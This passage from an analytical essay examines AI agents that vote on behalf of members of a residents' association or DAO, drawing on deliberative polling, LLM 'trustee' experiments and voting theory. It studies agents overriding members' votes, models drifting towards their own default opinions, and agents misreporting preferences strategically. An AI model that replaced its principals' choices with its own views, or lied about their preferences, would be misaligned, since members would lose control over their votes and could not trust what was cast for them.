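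An operator can get this wrong without bad intentions, by correcting some voters' mistakes and overlooking others'. Suppose 10 of the 35 households that rank insulation first believe it will cure their damp, when the damp comes from a broken gutter that the repair fund would pay to fix. On learning this, they would put the repair fund first. If the AI agent corrects only the fee-cutters' mistake, insulation beats the repair fund by 55 to 45, but if it corrects both mistakes, the repair fund wins by the same margin. A managing agent that earns a commission on building work would have an obvious interest in finding only the fee-cutters' mistake.

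The model's own leanings are another likely source of bias. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *From Delegates to Trustees* that when language models weighed simulated voters' long-term interests on contested issues, the models' votes generally moved towards their default positions. It is easy to mistake such a shift for the voters' better judgment.

Shemmer's limit helps less than it might seem, because any operator can claim that its reasoning would be justifiable in principle. Showing voters the reasoning is a much better safeguard, but it has a drawback. Yudkowsky thought that an AI carrying out humanity's extrapolated wishes should not argue with people or even display its reasoning, because people ought to invent their own philosophies. This worry makes sense if the AI is so impressive that everybody would defer to it. A residents' association has more to fear from an agent that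 changes people's votes without explaining why.

Operators can also correct only for mistakes of fact, as some economists do when they measure people's welfare. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* bases its account of welfare on choice, and uses other evidence, such as what people say about their own well-being, to work out what they would choose if they were correctly informed. Outsiders can check the agent's factual claims. If it claims that insulation pays back in ten years, the fee-cutters can hire their own surveyor. The agent would still have to predict how each household would respond to the fact, but it could test its predictions by informing a few households and seeing what they do.

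### The right to be wrong

Even a perfectly accurate agent might not be entitled to change somebody's vote. Most people think that adults may marry badly, invest foolishly and vote for hopeless candidates, and that others may argue with them but not decide for them. If the agent may replace the owner's ballot whenever she is mistaken, her vote counts only when it is correct, which means that the agent controls the vote and she only supplies evidence.

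The usual defence of this right is strongest when mistakes fall mainly on the person who makes them. An owner who buys a bad mattress is the one who sleeps badly, but if 20 owners vote on false information, the renters are cold too. That gives everyone a reason to want better-informed voters, but it is a poor reason to override some of them. The fee-cutters' opponents would want their own mistaken votes to count, and no one has agreed to let an agent decide which errors matter.

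Letting people make mistakes can also help them learn. Yudkowsky's list of ways to help Fred includes letting him choose the empty box, so that he learns to be careful with future boxes. If the association cuts the fee and everyone complains about the cold in January, the owners will understand the next insulation proposal much better than if an agent had quietly settled the matter for them. This argument depends on voters being able to try again. They can easily reverse a wrong vote on next year's fee, but a DAO that votes away its treasury may not get it back.

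An owner can still ask for help, for instance by instructing her agent to correct her whenever she has plainly got a number wrong. The agent would then be following her instructions, but if she never looked at its reasons, the political philosopher Cristina Lafont would object that she was deferring blindly.

### Between obeying and overriding

In most reasonable designs, the agent tells the member what she seems to have got wrong and gives her a chance to reconsider, rather than carrying out every vote without comment or replacing votes without asking. Many members won't answer, so it matters a great deal what the agent does when they don't.

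Suppose the agent sends the savings figures to the 20 households that would switch to insulation if they read them. Eight read the message and change their vote, but the other 12 never open it.

| What the agent does for the 20 households | R against G | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Casts the votes they gave, without comment | 35 to 65 | G (repair fund) |
| Sends the figures and keeps the old vote unless a household changes it | 43 to 57 | G (repair fund) |
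| Sends the figures and abstains for households that don't answer | 43 to 45 | G (repair fund) |
| Sends the figures and switches the vote unless a household objects | 55 to 45 | R (insulate) |
| Switches the votes without asking | 55 to 45 | R (insulate) |

Switching unless a household objects gives the same result here as switching without asking, because nobody who fails to open a message can object to it, though it sounds much more respectful. Keeping the old vote respects what the 12 households said, but it means acting on a belief the agent has good evidence against. Keeping the old vote still seems the better default for personal agents, since a member at least knows what she said and can predict how her agent will vote.

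The default could also vary with the stakes. Yudkowsky's idea that stopping something should take less agreement than bringing it about can be adapted to a single voter. If an agent suspects that its member has misunderstood a proposal to spend the whole treasury, it could ask for a delay, or abstain until she answers. It would need much better evidence to vote for a rival plan that she has never supported. Insulation is hard to undo once installed, so the agent should be slower to switch a member's vote in favour of it than in favour of a one-year fee change.

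An agent that drafts proposals can also change the options people choose between. Fred's friend could move the diamond from box B to box A, so that Fred gets what he wants by choosing the box he asked for. The association's agent could do the same openly, by drafting a plan that pays for the insulation with a fifteen-year loan. If the interest rate is low enough, the repayments would be less than the £300 a year that each household saves on heating. Owners who wanted the fee cut because they were short of money each month could then vote for insulation without anyone having to guess what they would think on reflection. Those who dislike borrowing or scaffolding could still vote against it.

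## How reflective preferences are estimated, and what the experiments found

To act on what a member would want after reflection, an agent needs an estimate of it. Researchers have tried to estimate such preferences by comparing informed voters with uninformed ones, bringing people together to deliberate, interviewing people about the values behind their opinions, and asking language models to judge people's interests. These methods measure slightly different things, and on some issues they produce opposite results.

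### Comparing informed and uninformed voters

The cheapest method needs only a survey. If two voters are alike in age, income, religion and so on, but one knows much more about politics, the better-informed voter's choice is some evidence of how the other would vote with the same knowledge. The political scientist Larry Bartels applied this idea in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), using surveys of the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992.

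Let x be a list of a voter's social characteristics, and let k be how well informed she is, from 0 to 1, based on the interviewer's rating. The model has the form

P(votes for a given candidate) = Φ[k(b · x) + (1 − k)(c · x)]

Here b contains the weight of each characteristic among fully informed voters, c contains the weights among voters who know nothing, and Φ is a curve that converts any number into a probability. The survey data give the best estimates of b and c. Setting k to 1 then gives the probability that a fully informed person with the same characteristics would vote for the candidate.

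On average, people's actual probabilities differed from these informed estimates by about ten percentage points. In a later essay, *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels puts actual votes about halfway between fully informed votes and coin tosses. Many, but not all, of the errors cancelled out across the electorate. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have among fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better. The errors shifted election results by three points on average, enough to change the winner of a close election.

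In the association, this method would compare owners who have read a surveyor's report on insulation with similar owners who haven't. Suppose 70% of the ground-floor owners who read it prefer insulation to the repair fund, against 40% of those who didn't. The method would give every ground-floor owner who hasn't read it a 70% chance of preferring insulation after doing so. But some of the 30-point gap may exist because the owners who read the report already liked the idea or plan to stay longer. A regression can adjust for their plans if the survey asked about them, but not for traits that nobody measured.

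Well-informed voters also make mistakes. Bartels notes that in 1988 a majority of strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. Mistakes like this are often most common among people who know a lot about politics. If an agent treats their votes as the standard, it will repeat their mistakes when it represents anyone who resembles them.

Even without these problems, the estimate would describe types of people, like the predictions in the Brazilian study. It might show that 20 of the 45 fee-cutting households would switch, but not which 20.

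### Bringing people together to deliberate

A more direct method is to let people reflect and then ask them. In a *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a random sample of voters answers a questionnaire, spends a few days discussing the issues, and then confidentially answers the same questionnaire again. Participants don't have to agree on anything.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one such poll, America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from around the United States completed a long weekend of discussion in Dallas. They read briefing materials that experts with opposing views had checked, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts. Before and after, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. A control group of 844 people answered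 the same questions without attending, and their views hardly changed.

The participants' views changed a lot. Republican support for reducing the number of refugees fell from 65% to 34%. According to the organisers' summary, *America in One Room*, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats moved more on economic policy. Their support for a $15 federal minimum wage fell by 23 points, and their support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell by 40 points. Participants' score on seven knowledge questions rose from 46% to 60%, compared with a one-point rise in the control group.

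Not every gap between the parties narrowed. Republicans and Democrats ended slightly further apart on a "Green New Deal" of large public investments in infrastructure and renewable energy, though the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The movement among people with the strongest views also needs careful interpretation. Republicans who had given the refugee proposal a 10 gave it 6.5 on average afterwards, but someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or move down. Careless answers alone would therefore produce some movement of this kind, which is one reason the control group matters.

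Facts alone may not have changed people's minds. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts of the process separately, in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. This is a problem for the statistical method, which attributes the difference between voters to what they know. It also suggests that an agent may not persuade owners to switch just by sending them a message about heating savings.

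It also makes the results harder to interpret. After the weekend in Dallas, 95% of participants agreed they had learned a lot about people very different from themselves. Some of the Republicans may have changed their minds about refugees because they learned new facts, and others because they felt more sympathy. An agent has less right to anticipate changes that come from sympathy.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of the same people in July 2020. The paper combines answers on the 26 most polarised proposals into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

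| Issue | Before the weekend | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

By then, about 70% of the change on immigration had disappeared, and more than 80% of the change on the economy. Compared with the control group, the lasting effect on policy views seems to have been roughly nil. (The participants did still differ from the control group in how they voted a year later, which the researchers put down to greater political engagement.)

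Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine the poll as a way of consulting the public, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, people forget things and go back to their usual friends and news. That is a good answer for a public body that will decide the following week, but less good for a personal agent that votes all year. If the agent votes in July according to its member's September opinion, she may object. She may have forgotten what she learned or escaped the influence of an unusual weekend, and the before-and-after figures don't show which explanation is right.

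A deliberative poll also estimates what a population would think, not what each absent person would. Suppose the association invites 15 of its 45 fee-cutting households to a day of discussion, and 7 of them come to prefer insulation to the repair fund. The best guess is that 21 of the 45 would do the same after such a discussion. But with such a small sample, the true number could easily be anywhere from 11 to 31, so insulation might fall short of the 16 it needs to win if nobody else changes their mind.

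Deliberation also takes a lot of time. Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides* describes a later poll in which 175 voters spent a weekend considering 65 proposals. A DAO that votes on thousands of decisions could do this only for a few important ones, or for general principles that its agents would then apply.

### Asking for the values behind an opinion

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to record the values behind people's opinions. They define a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for its own sake. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because being open is just a practical requirement.

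In one study, researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and asked each how a chatbot should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion or one about a boy who wouldn't do his homework. A GPT-4 chatbot interviewed the participants about what they paid attention to when making similar choices themselves, and turned their answers into a short "values card" that they could edit. Almost all of them (97%) ended up with a card, including people who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

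The researchers then linked the cards in a *moral graph*, a network in which each link runs from one value to a wiser one. They built the links as follows:

1. GPT-4 grouped cards that might be better or worse versions of one another.
2. For a pair of cards, it wrote a story about a fictional person who moved from the first value to the second. The story explained what both values were really about and what the person had come to understand.
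3. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser.
4. If a majority agreed, the researchers added a link from the first value to the second. The link applied only in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress.

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links. The researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the winning value in each context. A value scores well if many links lead to it, especially from values that score well themselves. This can favour a value that few people start with but many come to recognise as an improvement. In the abortion case, "Informed Autonomy" was the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion. It rose towards the top as participants added links, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the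 method can find expertise, though it is only one example.

If people accept the wiser values even when they started elsewhere, the graph could help an agent predict how they would change on reflection. The paper's main evidence for this is a figure of 89%, which the main text and an appendix describe differently. In the main text, 89% of participants agreed that their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. In the appendix, people whose value others had judged less wise endorsed the winning value over their own in 89% of cases. The appendix claim would be impressive, but the main-text claim is much weaker, because someone can think that a fair process ranked her value low and still prefer that value. Relying only on the weaker claim seems safer.

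Another difficulty is that the researchers designed the stories to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that GPT-4's own biases may have affected the result, and they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by showing a second group stories in which people's values change in the opposite direction. If a majority also judged those changes to be wiser, the links would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than people's values.

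An agent would also have to turn values into votes. Two owners might both want to spare their neighbours burdens they can't bear, yet one could favour the fee cut because she is thinking of a pensioner, and the other could favour insulation because he is thinking of a child with asthma. The researchers expect that in some conflicts one side's gain will simply be the other's loss, and for these they suggest another method, such as voting. Who pays for the insulation is probably one of these conflicts.

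In 2025, Edelman and colleagues, a much larger group that includes all three researchers, developed the idea. They argue for "thick models of value", which would record why people want things and separate values from habits, fads and outside pressure. An ordinary ranking can't do this, because someone who puts her career before her relationships produces the same ranking whether she is ambitious or her family is pushing her.

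They also want institutions to preserve this information as they pass it on. In their example, a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" at a social media company and then quarterly revenue in the market. Similarly, in the association, an owner's worry about her child's health could become a vote for insulation and then a line in a builder's budget. The builder might meet that budget by leaving the child's bedroom uninsulated.

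Another aim is to apply values to new situations. An agent given an owner's reasons for supporting the insulation might be able to represent her in a decision about a new boiler without another long interview. This would be very useful for a community with many decisions to make, but Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

### Asking an AI trustee

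Fulay and colleagues skipped the reflection and had language models judge directly what would be good for people. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents), with details such as their jobs, incomes, families and religions.

The researchers chose ten policies they considered contested, on subjects such as the minimum wage, abortion and immigration. They added five on which experts largely agree: limiting carbon emissions, allowing genetically modified food, keeping tariffs low, adding fluoride to water, and requiring vaccinations for school. They wrote a reversed version of each policy, so that a vote for one was roughly a vote against the other.

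They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and a smaller model from each company, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku. Each model first gave its own view of every policy, with no voter in mind. This was its *default*. As a delegate, the model then predicted how each person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good it would be for that person if the policy passed and if it failed, in the short term and the long term. The researchers combined the scores like this:

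U(yes) = w × short(yes) + (1 − w) × long(yes)

U(no) = w × short(no) + (1 − w) × long(no)

The trustee votes yes if U(yes) is larger. The number w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the short term.

For example, Claude scored universal healthcare for Maria, a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents. It gave her 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term if the policy passed, and 75 and 50 if it failed. With a weight of w on the short term, U(yes) is 70 − 15w and U(no) is 50 + 25w, so the trustee votes yes whenever w is below 0.5. As a delegate, Claude had predicted that she would vote no.

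In another version, the models scored six consecutive five-year periods, and the researchers gave each period after the first d times the weight of the one before. All the periods count equally if d is 1, while the last counts 1/32 as much as the first if d is 0.5.

The change from delegate to trustee could matter more than how the formula weights the short and long term. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that Margaret, a Republican in poor health who believes in self-reliance, would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65. As a trustee, it scored the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, against 50 and 40 without it. The trustee therefore votes yes for every value of w, so taking a longer view doesn't explain the change in her vote. Her vote changes because the trustee counts her money and security but not her belief in self-reliance, which she might keep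 however long she reflected.

On the contested policies, the trustees' votes moved towards the models' own opinions. GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63% of the time when it acted as a delegate and 83% when it acted as a trustee with most of the weight on the long term. The figure rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet, from 65% to 78% for Claude Haiku and from 62% to 73% for GPT-4o mini. Average support for more immigration across the four models rose from 59% to 92%.

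Switching from delegate to trustee instructions changed votes much more for some groups than for others. On contested policies, votes cast on behalf of Republicans matched the models' defaults 19% of the time under the delegate instructions and almost 62% under the trustee instructions. For independents, the rate rose only from 78% to 81%, and for Democrats it fell from 92% to 86%. It rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, and from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. A community that gave everyone the same kind of trustee would therefore override some members far more often than others.

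On the settled policies, votes generally moved towards the experts' position. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for instance, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues think that trustees may improve decisions where there is good expert knowledge, but that they bring in the models' biases where there isn't.

The experiment can't really separate these two effects. On the settled policies, the models' defaults already matched the experts almost everywhere, so a vote that moved towards the experts also moved towards the default. A trustee would produce this result whether it reasoned carefully about each person or repeated its own opinion. The near-unanimity on carbon limits suggests at least some repetition. The trustees were supposed to judge what was good for each person, and among 100 people with different jobs and incomes, a few would probably lose more than they gained.

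Researchers could separate the effects by asking questions on which a model's default is wrong. Suppose a model generally favours insulation, but a surveyor finds that insulating this building would trap damp in the walls. If the trustee then voted against insulating it, that would be some evidence of judgment.

Some of the movement may also have come from a tendency to say yes. Acting as a trustee, Claude Haiku always voted to allow genetically modified food, but when the proposal was to ban it, it voted for the ban 86% of the time. GPT-4o mini's votes moved strongly towards its defaults on the original wordings of the contested policies, but slightly away from them on the reversed wordings. GPT-4o's votes moved towards its defaults on both, so its drift looks more genuine. Fulay and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini wasn't capable enough to give reliable scores.

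The deliberative poll in Dallas offers a rough comparison. The table's figures for simulated voters are averages over the four models.

| Issue | Real voters' support, before and after deliberating | Simulated voters' support, with a delegate and with a trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Higher minimum wage | 54% to 39% | 66% to 91% |
| Universal health cover | 48% to 40% | 65% to 99% |
| More immigration | 60% to 80% | 59% to 92% |
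| Cutting carbon emissions | 61% to 72% | 75% to nearly 100% |

The trustees moved in the same direction as the real voters on immigration and emissions, but in the opposite direction on the minimum wage and healthcare. The two groups considered differently worded proposals. The real voters considered a minimum wage of exactly $15, "Medicare for All", visas for low-skilled workers, and taxes or other market incentives to reduce emissions. They also judged policies for the whole country, while the trustees scored benefits to one person. A shop worker might gain from a higher minimum wage and still decide, after hearing the arguments, that it would close too many shops in small towns. Even so, nobody should assume that an AI trustee's vote is how a person would vote after thinking harder.

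All the voters in the trustee experiment were simulated. Language models produced the biographies, the predicted votes and the supposedly better votes, so the results show how the models' output changed with the instructions, not whether any real person's interests were served. The models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently, but better models won't necessarily have a smaller gap between delegate and trustee. On the contested policies, the gap was 20 points for GPT-4o and 10 for GPT-4o mini, and 15 for Claude Sonnet and 13 for Claude Haiku.

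### Testing an agent against real reflection

Fulay and colleagues tested agents without having anyone reflect. A good test would add agents to a deliberative poll, where participants do reflect. Before a weekend of discussion, each participant would vote, and her agent would record a prediction of how she would vote afterwards. She would then deliberate without seeing the prediction, and vote again.

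The overall share of correct predictions would be a poor measure of how well the agent predicts changes of mind. If 80 of 100 owners don't change their minds, an agent that never predicts a change will be right 80% of the time. It is more informative to look at the cases where the agent would have changed someone's vote. Suppose it would have switched 20 owners from the repair fund to insulation, and after the weekend 13 of them prefer insulation while 7 still prefer the repair fund. Switching all 20 would have produced 7 wrong votes, compared with 13 if the agent had left them alone.

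Wrongly overriding someone may be worse than carrying out her mistake, so being right more than half the time may not be enough to justify switching a vote. Let p be the probability that the agent's change is right, and let m be how many times worse a wrong override is than an uncorrected mistake. Switching is better only if p > m(1 − p), or equivalently p > m/(1 + m). If a wrong override is twice as bad, the agent needs to be right more than two thirds of the time. In this example it is right only 65% of the time, so it should leave the votes alone. The members would have to choose m themselves, and those who value their independence would presumably choose a high number.

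A control group should vote twice without deliberating, because some people change their answers for no particular reason. Researchers should also report results separately for voters who share the agent's default opinions and for those who don't.

After the second vote, participants could see how their agents would have voted and say whether they accept it. A person might accept a vote that differs from her own, for instance if the agent noticed a drawback that nobody mentioned during the weekend. But people may also accept a vote because the agent argues for it persuasively. Some participants should therefore see the opposite of their agent's vote, with an equally well-written reason. If they accept it as often as the others accept their agents' actual votes, acceptance is no evidence that the agents represented people well. Asking everyone again a few months later would show whether those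 who accepted their agent's vote still do.

People who never open their agent's messages would be the hardest to test, because they are unlikely to volunteer for a weekend of discussion. Researchers could pay a random sample of them to attend, but those who came might still differ from those who stayed at home.

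## Combining conflicting preferences into one decision

An agent that knows exactly what every household wants, today or on reflection, still has to combine those wishes into one plan. In the owners' rankings given earlier, with one vote per household, 45 households rank cutting the fee (F) first, the repair fund (G) second and insulation (R) third, 35 rank the plans R, G, F, and 20 rank them G, R, F. Each plan wins under at least one aggregation rule that sensible people have defended.

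### Four rules, three winners

Under *plurality*, each household names its first choice, and the plan with the most first choices wins.

*Pairwise majority* compares the plans two at a time. A plan that beats every other plan wins, and theorists call it the Condorcet winner.

Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the *Borda count*, which gives each option points for its position in each voter's ranking. With three plans, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0.

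*Total benefit* adds up how much each household would gain from each plan. Rankings don't show the size of those gains, so suppose the agent has also asked every household to rate the plans from 0 to 10. On average, the 45 households that want the fee cut give F a 4, G a 3 and R a 2. The 35 that want insulation give R a 10, G a 3 and F a 0, and the 20 that want the repair fund give G a 10, R an 8 and F a 0.

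| Rule | F (cut the fee) | G (repair fund) | R (insulate) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices) | 45 | 20 | 35 | F |
| Pairwise majority (head-to-head wins) | 0 | 2 | 1 | G |
| Borda count (points) | 90 | 120 | 90 | G |
| Total benefit (sum of ratings) | 180 | 440 | 600 | R |

Plurality is easy to explain, but it counts only each household's first choice. Here the winner is a plan that 55 of the 100 households rank last.

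The argument for pairwise majority is that if a group chooses anything but the Condorcet winner, a majority can object that they preferred the Condorcet winner. If the association chose insulation, 65 households could object that they preferred the repair fund.

Borda count uses each voter's full ranking and favours plans that few people rank low, but it can defeat a plan that most people rank first. If 60 households ranked the plans F (the fee cut), G (the repair fund), R and 40 ranked them G, R, F, the repair fund would beat the fee cut by 140 points to 120, even though a majority put the fee cut first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts it as a failure when Borda count passes over a Condorcet winner like the fee cut, but the 40 households that ranked the fee cut last might disagree.

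Only total benefit takes account of how damp the bedrooms are, but it overrides 65 households based on self-reported ratings that nobody can check.

### When majorities go round in a circle

Some sets of rankings have no Condorcet winner. Suppose instead that 40 households rank the plans fee cut, repair fund, insulation; 35 rank them insulation, fee cut, repair fund; and 25 rank them repair fund, insulation, fee cut. The fee cut beats the repair fund by 75 to 25, the repair fund beats insulation by 65 to 35, and insulation beats the fee cut by 60 to 40. Each household's ranking is consistent, but whichever plan the association adopts, at least 60 households would prefer the same alternative to it.

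Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner. If the association first votes on G against R and then puts the winner against F, F wins. Starting with F against G leads to R, and starting with R against F leads to G. A governance agent that has no vote and only draws up the agenda would in effect decide the question.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences can't form a circle if the options can be placed along one line and everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. The association's original rankings fit this pattern because the plans run from least spending to most (F, G, R) and nobody ranks the middle one last. In the circular example, 35 households rank it last because they want the building fixed properly or their money back. An agent can check for a circle before a vote, and if it finds one, it should at least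 tell the members that the order of voting will matter.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a general result about rules that take every member's ranking and produce a ranking for the whole group. He wanted such a rule to meet these conditions:

- It works for any rankings that the members might have (*unrestricted domain*).
- It always produces a proper ranking of all the options, with no circles.
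- If every member prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y (*unanimity*).
- The group's order of x and y depends only on how each member orders x and y, and not on where they put some third option (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).
- No single member gets their way on every pair of options whatever everybody else wants (*no dictator*).

Arrow proved that with three or more options and at least two members, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority fails because it can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Plurality and Borda count violate independence. Under plurality, F finishes above R by 45 to 35. If the 20 households that rank the repair fund first moved R above it, R would finish above F by 55 to 45, even though no household had changed its ranking of F against R. Under Borda count, the same change would turn a 90 to 90 tie into a 110 to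 90 lead for R.

If an operator says that an agent ranks options purely by members' preferences, with no other choices built in, somebody should ask which of Arrow's conditions the agent gives up. A more capable model can't satisfy them all, because the conditions contradict one another however much data or computing power the agent has.

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that results like Arrow's leave the idea of a popular will with little meaning. If he were right, a community would have no collective values for an agent to represent.

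That doesn't follow, because Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, and a community has only one set at a time. The owners' actual rankings contain no circle, and the repair fund beats both other options.

The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings alone. Amartya Sen and others showed that a rule can meet conditions like Arrow's if it can also use how much each person would gain, measured on a shared scale. One such rule picks the option with the greatest total benefit. Arrow's independence condition then seems less compelling, because where a household ranks a third option can indicate how strongly it prefers one of the other two.

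Households can also share values but rank the plans differently. All 100 may want dry bedrooms, low bills and no pensioner forced to move out, and still disagree about which plan to put first. The theorem does count against a narrower idea, that the community has one correct ranking of the plans which any good procedure would find.

### Reasons to misreport

Arrow assumed that the rankings were honest. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options could win, then either one person dictates the result or someone can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

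The 20 households that want the repair fund are in that situation under plurality. If they vote honestly, the fee cut wins, which is the option they like least. If they all name insulation as their first choice instead, insulation wins by 55 to 45, and it would still win if only 11 of them did so.

Misreporting can also backfire. Under Borda count, the 35 households that want insulation might try to defeat the repair fund by ranking it last. The fee cut, which they like least, would then win with 125 points, to 90 for insulation and 85 for the repair fund.

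People often miscalculate how to vote strategically, or never try. A personal agent with some idea of how others would vote could work this out before every ballot, so strategic voting might become much more common. Members would need to decide whether to let their agents lie about their preferences. If they do, the votes will no longer be a reliable record of what people want.

People can still gain by misreporting their preferences when they give ratings instead of rankings, as a broader theorem of Gibbard's shows. If the 45 fee-cutting households rated the repair fund at 10 and insulation at 0, the repair fund would beat insulation by 755 points to 510. Those households prefer the repair fund to insulation, so they would get a better result by exaggerating.

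The association could instead use *random dictatorship*, drawing one ballot at random and adopting its first choice. No household gains by lying, because its ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the household wants its true favourite at the top. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this as its main example of a rule that resists manipulation when people's preferences shape an AI system. The association's draw would produce the fee cut 45% of the time, insulation 35% and the repair fund 20%. The expected total benefit is 379, compared with 440 from choosing the repair fund. Few owners would be happy to settle a thirty-year investment this way, though a draw may look fairer over many small decisions.

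### Comparing one household's benefit with another's

Insulation's 600 points depend on counting every household's points equally. If each point from the 45 households that favor the fee cut were worth five times as much, the repair fund would win with 980, against 960 for insulation and 900 for the fee cut. At seven times as much, the fee cut would win with 1,260. Those households would make the same choices whichever weight was right, so their choices can't show which one to use.

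An agent could stretch each household's ratings so that its worst plan gets 0 and its best gets 10. The fee-cutters' ratings would become F 10, G 5, R 0, and the repair fund would win with 530, against 510 for insulation. This method assumes that every household has the same amount at stake, even though it looks neutral. The owner with damp bedrooms and the owner who mildly prefers lower bills would each get a ten-point range.

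The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation can settle how much something matters to one person compared with another, and many economists afterwards tried to do without such comparisons. But people make them constantly in ordinary life. Almost anyone would readily say that insulation matters more to a child with asthma than a slightly lower fee does to a wealthy owner. Evidence such as damp readings might well show that some households have much more at stake, but it couldn't distinguish a factor of four from a factor of five, and insulation loses its lead at a factor of about 4.6.

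Even with a common scale, benefits can be combined in ways other than adding them. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) compare an option that gives everyone 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but somebody who cares about equality will prefer the first. For the association, a rule based only on the worst-off households would select the repair fund, because its lowest rating is 3, compared with 2 for insulation and 0 for the fee cut.

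A rule that protects the worst-off needs even more information than a total does. If we add 5 to every rating from the fee-cutting households, the differences between their ratings stay the same, so their choices would too, and insulation keeps its 160-point lead over the repair fund. But insulation's lowest rating rises to 7, so insulation now wins under the rule that protects the worst-off. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak conditions, only a weighted sum avoids this problem. An agent designed to protect the worst-off must therefore identify them from something other than people's choices between plans.

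### The voting rule inside human-feedback training

Many AI systems combine people's preferences without anyone having chosen a voting rule. Bachmann and colleagues observe that in AI development this step usually happens implicitly or not at all. The best-studied case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. People pick the better of two answers, many times over. Developers then fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a single score, and train the language model to produce answers with high scores. An operator could train a community agent the same way, by showing owners pairs of draft plans.

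The reward model usually rests on a formula by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(x) is the score of option x, the formula predicts that

share of people who prefer x to y = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal and near-unanimity when the gap between them is large. It suits a group whose members are all trying to judge the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. When applied to the association, it treats the 45 households that prefer the fee cut to the repair fund as mistaken.

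Developers fit one set of scores to everybody's comparisons, and this turns out to rank the options by Borda count. Let P(x ≻ y) be the actual share of people who prefer x to y, and let D describe how often each option appears in the comparisons. The Borda score of x is the average of P(x ≻ y) over options y drawn from D, which is x's average win rate. Training looks for the scores that minimise

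L(r) = − average over x and y of P(x ≻ y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y))

The theorem, as Halpern and colleagues state it, is that the best-fitting scores satisfy r(x) > r(y) exactly when x has a higher Borda score than y. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a model free to give each option any finite score. The proof is short:

1. At the minimum, a tiny change in r(x) can't reduce L, so the derivative of L with respect to r(x) is zero. Working this out shows that the average of σ(r(x) − r(z)), over options z drawn from D, equals the Borda score of x. In other words, the scores predict each option's average win rate correctly.
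2. That average depends on x only through r(x), so we can write it as f(r(x)), with the same function f for every option.
3. σ rises as its input rises, so f does too. An option with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher r.

If owners compare every pair of plans equally often, the repair fund wins 60% of its comparisons and the other two win 45% each. The best-fitting scores put the repair fund about 0.41 above the other two, which tie. The agent would rate a plan with a total benefit of 180 and one with a total benefit of 600 as equally good.

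Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that does not use a separate reward model, also follows Borda scores. They warn that the method can therefore favour options nobody much likes. In their example, a third of readers love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the best average win rate, even though long and short ones each bring more total benefit.

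They also show that the result depends on which options people compare. They used a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and others favoured each of the four possible answers. The answer with the highest Borda score was each group's second or third favourite. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons gave a different answer the highest score, and collecting more data would not have prevented this.

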